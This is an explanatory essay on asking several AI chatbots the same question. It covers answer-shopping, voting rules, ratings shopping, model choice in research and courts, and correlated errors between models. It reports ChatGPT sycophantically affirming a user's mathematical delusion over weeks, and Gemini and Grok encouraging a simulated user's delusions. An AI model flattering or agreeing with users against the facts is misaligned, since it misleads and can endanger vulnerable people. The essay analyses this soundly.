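# Consulting several AI advisers: when their disagreement protects the user and when choice removes the protection

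## What it means to ask several AI models the same question

Many people now take advice from AI models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and some ask several models the same question before they act. An AI adviser is an AI model that a person consults for an answer or recommendation and then decides whether to follow. Several AI advisers that receive the same question form a panel, whether the user pastes the question into each one or uses a product that sends it to all of them. A panel can expose a mistake that the user would have missed with a single adviser. But one of the advisers may also approve something that a single adviser would have refused, and the user is free to act on that approval and ignore the other answers.

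### Two users with conflicting advice

On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, began asking ChatGPT about pi. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reconstructs the next three weeks. Within days ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the two of them had founded a new branch of mathematics, and soon afterwards that this mathematics could break the encryption banks and governments rely on. Brooks, who had not finished high school, repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. At its urging he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and dozens of researchers, but almost nobody replied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. He found that ChatGPT had agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and praised him as unique in 91%.

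Brooks consulted Google's Gemini twice. The first time his prompts were leading, as he later realised, and Gemini answered that if the theory held up, his mind would be "almost unprecedented in human history". This did not end his belief. On 24 May he opened a new chat and described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini replied that the chance of such a discovery being real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour Brooks passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT agreed that the work was fake. Michigan Public (2026) reports the same turning point, and adds that he had already begun to doubt the discovery when no one responded to him.

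The case shows that a second model can end a false belief. It is weaker evidence that a second model usually will, because that model had encouraged the same belief about a week earlier. Before asking it again, Brooks changed the wording and started a fresh conversation, and either change may have mattered more than switching from one company's chatbot to another's. Gemini also does not always challenge delusions. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London in which Gemini and Grok encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow the user down.

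Suppose a restaurant owner wants to borrow against her house to open a second branch, although the first one loses money. An AI model calculates that she couldn't meet the repayments from her present income and advises her to wait. A second model gives much the same answer. A third calls the plan bold and offers to draft the loan application. She accepts the offer, disregards the first two answers, and signs. If she had consulted only the first model, she would have received a warning and no advice that contradicted it.

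Brooks eventually got a second opinion, which is another answer that a person seeks to test the first, considering both when deciding. The restaurant owner went answer-shopping. She kept asking advisers until one gave the answer she wanted, then acted on that answer and ignored the rest. She was not necessarily being cynical, and may well have felt that three consultations were more careful than one.

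Protective disagreement is a conflict between advisers that gives the user a reason to check, delay or drop a mistaken decision. It occurred in both cases. Brooks acted on that reason, but the restaurant owner disregarded it.

Disagreement between models protects the user only when the decision is mistaken, and the disagreement alone can't show the user whether it is. If the restaurant owner's second branch would have prospered, the two warnings were false alarms. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) therefore uses agreement and disagreement between models to identify where a further check is needed and what kind, but not to settle which answer to accept. Settling that requires evidence from outside the models. Brooks had such evidence in the experts' silence, and the restaurant owner could have sought it by taking her accounts to the bank.

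### Why models differ, and why they flatter

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction many times, usually with some randomness, so even a single model can answer the same question in two ways. Models from two companies differ further because the companies use different training text, refine their models by different methods and add standing instructions that the user does not see. Answers can also depend on what a model has on record about the user. Milton notes that in April 2025 OpenAI had enabled ChatGPT to draw on a person's earlier chats. Brooks's own enthusiasm therefore influenced the answers he received, whereas his second conversation with Gemini started from a neutral question.

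After learning to predict text, most chatbots are trained further on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a scoring model on those choices to predict how much people would like a new answer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This makes models much more helpful, but it rewards whatever the raters like, and people often like to hear that they are right. This training is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or affirm the user when the facts or merits do not warrant it.

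Milton reports that an update in late April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter users so heavily that they complained, and the company withdrew the update. Brooks began his long exchange, with a question about pi, about a week after OpenAI promised to fix the problem. Adler's percentages suggest that plenty of flattery remained after the withdrawal.

Few users name sycophancy as their main complaint. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked users of AI chat tools to name the models' most frustrating limitation. Of 170 responses, 38 concerned invented facts and 5 concerned sycophancy. The other users may not have encountered sycophancy, or may have mistaken it for good judgement. Experiments can test more directly whether people prefer agreeable models.

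### The user as overseer

In AI safety, oversight means that people check what an AI system produces and can correct or stop it. The overseer is usually a developer, an auditor or a regulator. When someone consults several models at home, the models check one another, but the user is the overseer and decides how much weight to give those checks. The user also picks the models, words the question and decides when to stop asking. Nobody reviews these decisions, and the user is making them about their own plan.

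In a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain by the security company F-Secure (2026), 89.5% felt that checking chatbots was their responsibility, yet 35.5% of users rarely or never checked an answer that sounded confident. Lack of diligence is only part of the problem. Even in scholarly work, where checking is a professional duty, *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* identifies a risk that the researcher's own expectations and preferences will steer the process.

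### How many people consult more than one model

Many US adults use more than one AI system, though the figure depends heavily on what the survey counts. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew's breakdown by brand, *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), shows that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI, with Grok, Claude and Character.ai below 10% each. The shares for ChatGPT and Gemini add up to 68% of adults, but only 49% use any chatbot, so at least 19% of adults, or about four in ten chatbot users, use both.

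Enthusiasts use more models. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums in late 2025, and of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used two or more models in the previous six months and 52.9% had used three or more. *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (Kaye, 2026), a survey for the AI company Inflection, covered 1,000 Americans who had used a chatbot in the past week. On average they named 4.2 chatbots, counting Apple's Siri, that they used or had once used regularly, but the median respondent used just one daily. The lowest estimate, from app-tracking data in *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), is that about 20% of AI users have at least two apps. This misses people who open their second chatbot in a browser.

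Much of this is division of labour. Blacker takes the 20% as a sign that people find some apps better for certain tasks, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) also describes consumers who switch tools by task. For *One Is Not Enough* (2026), Pyo, Lee and colleagues had ten people in their twenties, all regular users of at least two models, keep a diary of their AI use for four days. Every participant had a primary model and turned to others when needed. Five split jobs into stages, for instance by collecting ideas from ChatGPT and having Claude polish the prose. Splitting a job this way doesn't provide a second opinion, because each model is asked to do something different.

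Four of the ten participants cross-checked, taking one model's answer to another when it had to be reliable. One pasted ChatGPT's output into Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, and then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct. Another gave ChatGPT Claude's answer in order "to provoke a debate". The study had only ten participants, selected because they used several models, so it can't show how common cross-checking is.

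The most direct figure on how many people compare AI tools' answers comes from Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, based on a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults. About half (51%) used AI tools to search for products, services and advice. Of those users, 23% often or always checked one AI tool's results against another's, or roughly 12% of all adults. The share was 36% among users who searched with AI at least a few times a week and 11% among less frequent users.

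A more recent American figure is lower. Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a marketing firm's press release on its April online survey of 2,127 adults, reports that 15% of AI users verify answers by asking a different AI tool. 72% use Google, and 41% ask the same tool follow-up questions, as Brooks did for most of three weeks.

The two surveys worded the question differently, so the gap between 23% and 15% is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries. Neither figure measures how often people go answer-shopping, because someone who cross-references to consider both answers would tick the same box as someone looking for a kinder one.

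### Choosing an adviser and choosing an answer

A person with access to several AI models can choose an adviser by deciding which model to rely on, for example from its track record, before seeing its answer to the current question. They can instead choose an answer by reading what several models wrote and then deciding which answer to follow.

People choose AI advisers for many reasons. One of Pyo and colleagues' participants switched whenever a new model scored higher on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix faults in real software. Another relied on experts' reviews on LinkedIn, and a third had stayed with Claude for writing after a good first impression. In the Which? survey, the most common reason for using any of the tools was that it was free, and the quality of the results was not a top reason for using any of them. Among ChatGPT users, 46% said they used it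 because it was well known, and 27% of Gemini users said they used it because it was the default in an app they already had.

Most of these are poor reasons to trust an adviser about a loan, but none of them depends on what the adviser will say about it. A model that catches most bad plans will therefore still catch most of them even if the user picked it because it was free.

That safeguard is gone once the user has seen the answers, because she can then choose the one she wanted to hear. The restaurant owner had no evidence that the third model was a better judge of loans than the first two. She followed it because it approved of her plan, so she learned almost nothing about the plan from its approval.

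However, choosing between answers also has an advantage, because a user can compare the reasons given for each. Brooks read the answers from both ChatGPT and Gemini and chose correctly. He had put each model's arguments to the other, and Gemini's answer explained why the experts had ignored him. He had hoped for the opposite answer, so wishful thinking is very unlikely to explain his choice.

Choosing an adviser comes close to choosing the answer when the user already knows the adviser's habits, as when somebody takes every plan to the model that approved the last five. A track record helps only if it shows how often the adviser was right on questions of the same kind. Brooks had come to trust ChatGPT after several years of help with emails, recipes and a worry about whether shepherd's pie could kill his dog, but that experience did not show whether it could recognise a breakthrough in mathematics.

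## How the rule for using several answers decides the result

The restaurant owner received two refusals and one approval, and she acted on the approval. Another user with the same three answers might have followed the majority and dropped the plan. How often a panel stops a bad plan depends on the user's rule for combining the answers as well as on the quality of the models.

### Any approval, a majority or all three

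Suppose a plan is bad and three models each have a 0.2 probability of wrongly approving it. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the probability of a mistake by another. A user who consults only one model gets a wrong approval 20% of the time.

If the user consults all three models and acts on any approval, the user drops a bad plan only when all three refuse it. Each refuses with probability 0.8, so all three refuse with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and the user goes ahead in the other 48.8% of cases. That is more than twice the 20% chance for a user who consults only one model.

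Under a majority rule, the plan needs at least two approvals. Exactly two models approve with probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096, since any of the three can be the one that refuses. All three approve with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so in total the bad plan goes ahead 10.4% of the time. If the user requires all three to approve, it goes ahead 0.8% of the time.

Requiring unanimous approval can block many good plans. If each of three models independently has a 0.2 probability of wrongly refusing a good plan, requiring all three to approve blocks 48.8% of good plans. Requiring a majority blocks 10.4%, and requiring only one approval blocks 0.8%.

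If half of all plans are good, acting on any approval and requiring unanimity each lead to the wrong decision 24.8% of the time. A single model errs 20% of the time, and the majority rule errs 10.4% of the time. These averages count going ahead with a bad plan and abandoning a good one as equally serious. If the first mistake does more than four times as much harm as the second, unanimity becomes the best rule for the same mix of plans. A ratio that high is plausible when the plan is to take out a loan against a house.

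Acting on any approval is the best rule in the opposite situation, when missing a good plan does more than four times as much harm as trying a bad one. A job seeker may waste an evening on a hopeless application, but could miss years of better pay by not sending a promising one. One encouraging answer out of three can therefore be reason enough to apply.

### How shopping weakens an approval

How strongly an answer supports a plan depends on how much more often models give that answer to good plans than to bad ones. In the example, a single model approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, so it is four times as likely to approve a good plan as a bad one, a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. If it approves a plan that the user first thought equally likely to be good or bad, the user should now put the chance that the plan is good at 80%.

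Suppose the user knows only that at least one of three models approved. That happens with 99.2% of good plans and 48.8% of bad ones, a ratio of about 2 to 1, so the same user should put the chance that the plan is good at 67%. With ten independent models, at least one would approve practically every good plan and 89% of bad ones, so a single approval would be almost worthless as evidence.

The ratio falls because "at least one approved" covers several sequences of answers that deserve very different weight:

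- If the first model approved, the ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of the plan.
- If the first refused and the second approved, the two answers cancel out.
- If two refused before the third approved, as happened to the restaurant owner, the ratio is 4 to 1 against the plan.

Starting from even odds, she should have given her plan a 20% chance of being good. Instead, she treated the third answer as if it were the only one, which would have justified 80%.

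Asking until a model approves therefore distorts the evidence only if the user ignores the refusals. Counting every answer also lets the user weigh agreement correctly. Three approvals out of three favour a good plan by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1.

### Shared mistakes and leading questions

Real models are unlikely to be independent, because the texts they learn from overlap. Error correlation is the degree to which different models are wrong on the same questions. To see its effect, suppose that half the time a single random draw decides whether all three models approve or all refuse, and the other half they answer independently. Each model still approves 20% of bad plans.

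When the models share a draw, the user in effect has one adviser, and every rule lets through 20% of bad plans. Averaging this with the independent case gives 34.4% for acting on any approval, 15.2% for a majority and 10.4% for unanimity. Correlated errors make it harder for an answer-shopper to find a model that disagrees with the others, but they also make the panel less useful for checking a plan. Unanimous approval of a bad plan becomes thirteen times as common as in the independent case, and three approvals out of three favour a good plan by only about 6 to 1.

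The user can also push every model towards the same mistake by asking a leading question, as Brooks did when he first asked Gemini about his theory. Suppose such a question raises each model's probability of wrongly approving from 0.2 to 0.4, and the models are otherwise independent. With three models, a bad plan then goes ahead 78.4% of the time if one approval is enough, 35.2% if a majority must approve, and 6.4% if all three must approve. A majority of three models asked a leading question therefore protects the user less than one model asked a neutral question, which wrongly approves 20% of the time.

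| Rule | Good plans blocked, independent models | Bad plans let through, independent models | Bad plans let through, single draw half the time | Bad plans let through, leading question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Any approval of three | 0.8% | 48.8% | 34.4% | 78.4% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 35.2% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.8% | 10.4% | 6.4% |

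### Publishing the best of several ratings

The seller of a bond or similar asset pays credit rating agencies to judge how safe it is, and can often choose which ratings the public sees. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) uses a mathematical model to explain how published ratings could be too high even if no agency is biased.

In their model, the seller can privately buy up to two ratings. Each equals the asset's true value plus a random error that averages zero. The seller then publishes both ratings, one or neither, and investors bid for the asset. The investors take a published rating at face value and don't suspect that the seller may have held back a worse one.

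If the seller had to publish every rating, the errors would cancel out on average. A seller who can choose which ratings to publish faces a trade-off. Hiding the lower rating raises the price by making the asset look more valuable, but publishing both raises it by making the asset look less risky. The seller therefore hides the lower rating when it is far enough below the higher one.

This selection produces a bias that none of the agencies introduced. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the higher of two independent ratings exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, a measure of the typical size of an error. Skreta and Veldkamp's seller stops at two ratings, but the same calculation gives 0.85 for the best of three and 1.16 for the best of five.

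The same arithmetic applies to scores from AI advisers. If a plan deserves 5 out of 10 and the models' scores are right on average, with a standard deviation of one point, a user who keeps only the highest of three scores will see 5.85 on average. If the plan is harder to judge and the standard deviation is two points, that average rises to about 6.7.

Skreta and Veldkamp call this spread in the errors "complexity". When an asset is simple, the agencies give it nearly identical ratings, so the seller gains little by choosing between them. As complexity rises, the ratings differ more, more sellers buy a second one, and the average bias in published ratings grows. More competition among agencies makes the problem worse because it gives the seller more ratings to choose from. But ratings of an extremely complex asset are so imprecise that investors hardly respond to them, so a second one is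 not worth buying.

Writing for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp connect their model with the 2008 financial crisis. Complex debt securities had defaulted far more often than simple corporate bonds with identical ratings, as the model would predict. But they accept that other causes probably contributed, including many agencies' shared mistake of underestimating how many mortgages would fail together.

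The analogy with AI advisers fails because the person deceived is different. The seller deceives investors, and shopping for ratings raises prices only while investors are unaware of it. If they fully understood the practice, they would treat a missing rating as bad news, and the seller would gain nothing by hiding one. The restaurant owner, however, had read all three answers. If the approval misled her, she had helped to mislead herself, perhaps by deciding that the first two models were too cautious. The analogy does hold if she shows only the approval to a business partner, who is then in the same position as the investors.

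Someone consulting AI models is worse off than the theory suggests for two other reasons. First, the seller in the theory pays for each rating, whereas another chatbot's answer costs the user almost nothing. Second, each agency in the theory is right on average, whereas a sycophantic model's answers are too favourable even before any selection.

### Choosing a model to get a research result

Some of the best measurements of the effects of choosing among models come from social science. Researchers often use large language models (LLMs) to label texts, for example marking each sentence of a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether two groups of texts differ. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses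 and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion.

When the human labels showed no difference between the groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of hypotheses. When the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. At least one combination also gave the correct conclusion in 99.2% of the cases without a difference and 96.2% of the cases with one. A researcher who wants a particular result can therefore usually find a model and prompt that produce it, and a reader who sees only the resulting labels cannot tell that they were chosen for that reason.

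These percentages apply when a user can act on any approval and has at least 90 attempts instead of three. Baumann and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the seven best models, each of which found a false difference about 27% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, at least one of the seven would find a false difference 89% of the time, even with a single prompt per model. The actual figure, with several prompts per model, was 69.7%. The models evidently tended to fail on the same hypotheses, which limited the opportunities for shopping, as in the worked example.

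The overlap also makes agreement a weaker safeguard. Requiring several combinations of model and prompt to support the same conclusion made hacking harder, but models that fail on the same hypotheses can still agree on a wrong conclusion.

Honest researchers were at risk too. Even with the best models, a single combination picked at random led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. Mistakes were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. These borderline results are like complex assets in the theory of ratings, because advisers disagree about them most and so give anyone selecting among their answers the most to choose from.

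Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them, so that they choose the advisers before seeing the answers. Human labels also helped. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, whereas adding model labels without a statistical correction raised them to 30–40%. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and larger ones made fewer mistakes, so the rates for current models may be lower.

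### Asking several chatbots what a legal text means

American judges often have to decide how an ordinary reader would understand a word in a law or contract. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, note that critics have long accused judges of "shopping" for the dictionary definition they prefer. In May 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, proposed chatbots as an additional source. He thought they were probably less open to manipulation than dictionaries, at least when the judge documents the research.

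Newsom tried this with several models in *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided that September. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and his sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The answer matched what he already thought, so he asked Claude too, to avoid relying on a convenient reply. When Claude gave slightly different answers to the same question, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat each time.

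All 30 answers shared what Newsom called a "common core", that physical restraint requires bodily contact or some tangible device. He published every answer in an appendix to his concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the court's decision. The answers did not change the outcome, because earlier rulings, which Newsom believed were wrong, required the court to uphold the longer sentence.

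Newsom wanted a genuine second opinion, but his 30 matching answers are much weaker evidence than matching answers from 30 independent advisers would be. They came from only three models, and ten answers from one model repeat whatever errors that model has. He also asked the models only for a general definition, and he himself took the harder step of applying it to a pointed gun.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) tested questions whose answers would settle a case more directly. In the earlier case where Newsom proposed using chatbots, ChatGPT had answered that installing an in-ground trampoline could count as "landscaping". Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and got the opposite answer. They traced the instability partly to chance differences in wording. When the model's definition of landscaping happened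 to contain the phrase "ordinary meaning", the odds that it would then classify the trampoline as landscaping fell by about 30%.

Changing the model had a larger effect in a dispute over a prenuptial agreement. The agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce, but the wife had filed twice, years apart, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. In an earlier study by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, an OpenAI model had favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. When Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the test with a later OpenAI model, it favoured the first by more than 2 to 1, so either spouse could have cited a model in support.

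Arbel and Hoffman advise judges to check one model's answer against another's, but this check can fail. When Grimmelmann and colleagues rephrased the question from the same dispute as multiple choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet both chose option A with a probability above 90%. They still chose option A after the researchers swapped the two filings. A judge who asked the question once would have seen two companies' models agree, but the agreement came from the order of the options and was no evidence about the contract. The form of the question can thus produce the single draw in the worked example.

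A larger experiment measured how much a litigant could change the answer by choosing the model or the wording. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance disputes. With the plainest wording, one model answered no in every dispute, and two answered yes in every dispute. In an earlier survey, most people had judged that the policy covered the loss in 84 of the disputes.

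The researchers also tried nine wordings of the question. The verdict was the same under every wording in only 9 of 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. The researchers warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the case rewords the question until a model gives the verdict they want.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for someone using a current chatbot. Many of the models were small or had received little training beyond predicting text, and some wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. In the other 70, a litigant would have had at least two wordings that reversed its usual verdict.

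Judges disagree about whether AI answers should count at all. In *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which the District of Columbia Court of Appeals rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge, while a dissenting judge cited its answers to support his position. Curl and colleagues object that the companies that build the models can shape the answers. Consulting models from several companies would reduce any one company's influence but would not remove a bias that they all share.

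The legal cases also test the worked example's assumption that every plan is either good or bad, and so every answer is right or wrong. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" presupposes a single correct answer. If competent English speakers differ over the trampoline, a majority of models can't settle the question, and a unanimous panel would hide the ambiguity. A judge would ordinarily compare the competing definitions and give reasons for choosing one.

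## How often different models make the same mistakes

A second model can expose a mistake in the first model's answer only by giving a different answer. How often that happens depends on how often both models get the same question wrong, and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

### Measuring shared errors

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4 questions, because 20% of 20% is 4%. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 12 and give the same wrong answer on 9 of those.

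Their rate of agreement when both are wrong is then 9 out of 12, or 75%. The correlation of their errors depends only on whether each answer is right, not on whether the wrong answers match. For two models with the same error rate e, it equals (b − e²)/(e(1 − e)), where b is the share of questions that both get wrong. Here that is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5, the same as in the earlier example where models shared a single draw half the time. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions.

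Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that a correlation treats two models as alike when they fail on the same question, even if their wrong answers differ. The rate of matching wrong answers leaves out how often the models fail together, so a user needs to know both. In the example, the second model exposes 11 of the first model's 20 mistakes, because it is right on 8 of those questions and gives a different wrong answer on 3. On the other 9, the user sees both models give the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent and the matching rate were still 75%, the second model would expose 17 of the 20.

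Researchers often convert a correlation into an effective number of independent advisers. Suppose N advisers each estimate a quantity, their errors have the same variance, and every pair of advisers has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times the variance of one adviser's error. For independent advisers, the factor is 1/N. So N correlated advisers reduce the variance only as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones would.

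For three models with ρ = 0.78, the effective number of models is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.78) = 3/2.56, or about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation would add almost nothing, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.28 here.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives the right ratio for raw errors only if every adviser's errors vary equally. The formula also describes averaging and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. It leaves out any bias that all the advisers share. If every model is ten points too optimistic, their average will be too, however low the correlation.

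### How often wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' wrong answers. It uses two public leaderboards and its own hiring test. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random picks among the wrong options. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly available models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, their answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. In the hiring test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

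Two models' mistakes matched more often if the models came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were of similar size. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining mistakes coincided, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure.

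A difference in brand is weak evidence that two models' opinions will differ. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a model from Google's Gemma family and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

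These leaderboards mostly cover models that their makers have since replaced, but newer models show the pattern too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The 15 models averaged about 75% on the questions, a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. A user who picked a model at random would therefore have gained almost ten points on average by following the majority. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

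At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and at least one was wrong on 69%. A user who consulted all of them would nearly always have seen the correct answer, usually along with a wrong one.

Some answers counted as shared mistakes are actually correct. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every usable answer was the same and contradicted the official answer. Human checkers had found errors in the official answers at about the same rate, so when models unanimously contradict the answer key, the key may be wrong. Scoring models against a key with such errors will overstate how often they make the same mistakes.

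### How much a panel is worth

The highest correlations between different companies' models come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The error correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the average correlation was still 0.78 after excluding questions where that seemed likely. The calculation above uses this value, and by that measure the three companies' models were equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters.

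Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which would make three people worth about two independent forecasters. The comparison is shaky because the human figures come from earlier research, not from these questions. Forecasting errors also overlap even when nobody is at fault. If three perfect forecasters each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and it lands heads, all three are off by 50 points in the same direction. But the models did share one real fault that averaging their forecasts would not have removed. On average, each overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

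Asking one model many times is usually worse than asking several different models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent copies. The market picked the true answer 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy working alone (70.2%), and a market of 40 copies did no better. Between models from different families the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten of them equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Telling the copies to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, helped nearly as much and lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

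The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have raised all these figures. Begin and colleagues also found that training on preferred answers was one cause of the copies' similarity. When they compared versions of the same model before and after this training, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Such training can also make models sycophantic, and sycophantic models will give matching answers when they all agree with the user.

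It is less clear that preference training makes different models alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained three small models on preferences and found the correlation between them fell slightly. Preference training may narrow the range of answers one model gives without making different models more likely to give the same answer.

Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models of 2026: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each correctly picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent models, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be. Five smaller, less accurate models had a correlation of only 0.20 among themselves and shared very few errors with the leading ones.

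Adding those five to a panel of six leading models doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, although its effective number was just 1.4, so the panel with the most independent advisers is not always the most accurate.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel of nine models from seven companies. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 items, but they were all wrong on 51. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9%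 of the time.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that level, even 30 models would be worth less than two models with uncorrelated errors.

| Source | Task | Advisers | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasting yes/no events | 3 models, three companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
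| Hossain and colleagues | Picking the better of two responses | 3 models, three companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Picking the true answer of two | 10 copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | Judging how two sentences relate | 9 models, seven companies | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Rough numerical estimates | 30 small models (projected) | 0.59 | 1.7 |

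Only the second row describes recent leading models, and OpenAI has since released a newer generation. Spiro, Begin and Kohli all relied at least partly on since-replaced models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The figures will have changed, but if more accurate models share more of their errors, the newest models' errors are unlikely to be more independent.

### When a second model catches the error

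A second model can be useful even when the effective number is low. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested whether one model could detect another's mistakes. The first model answered a question, and the second read the answer and calculated the probability of each word. In one example, Llama wrongly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and a Qwen model assigned that date a low probability.

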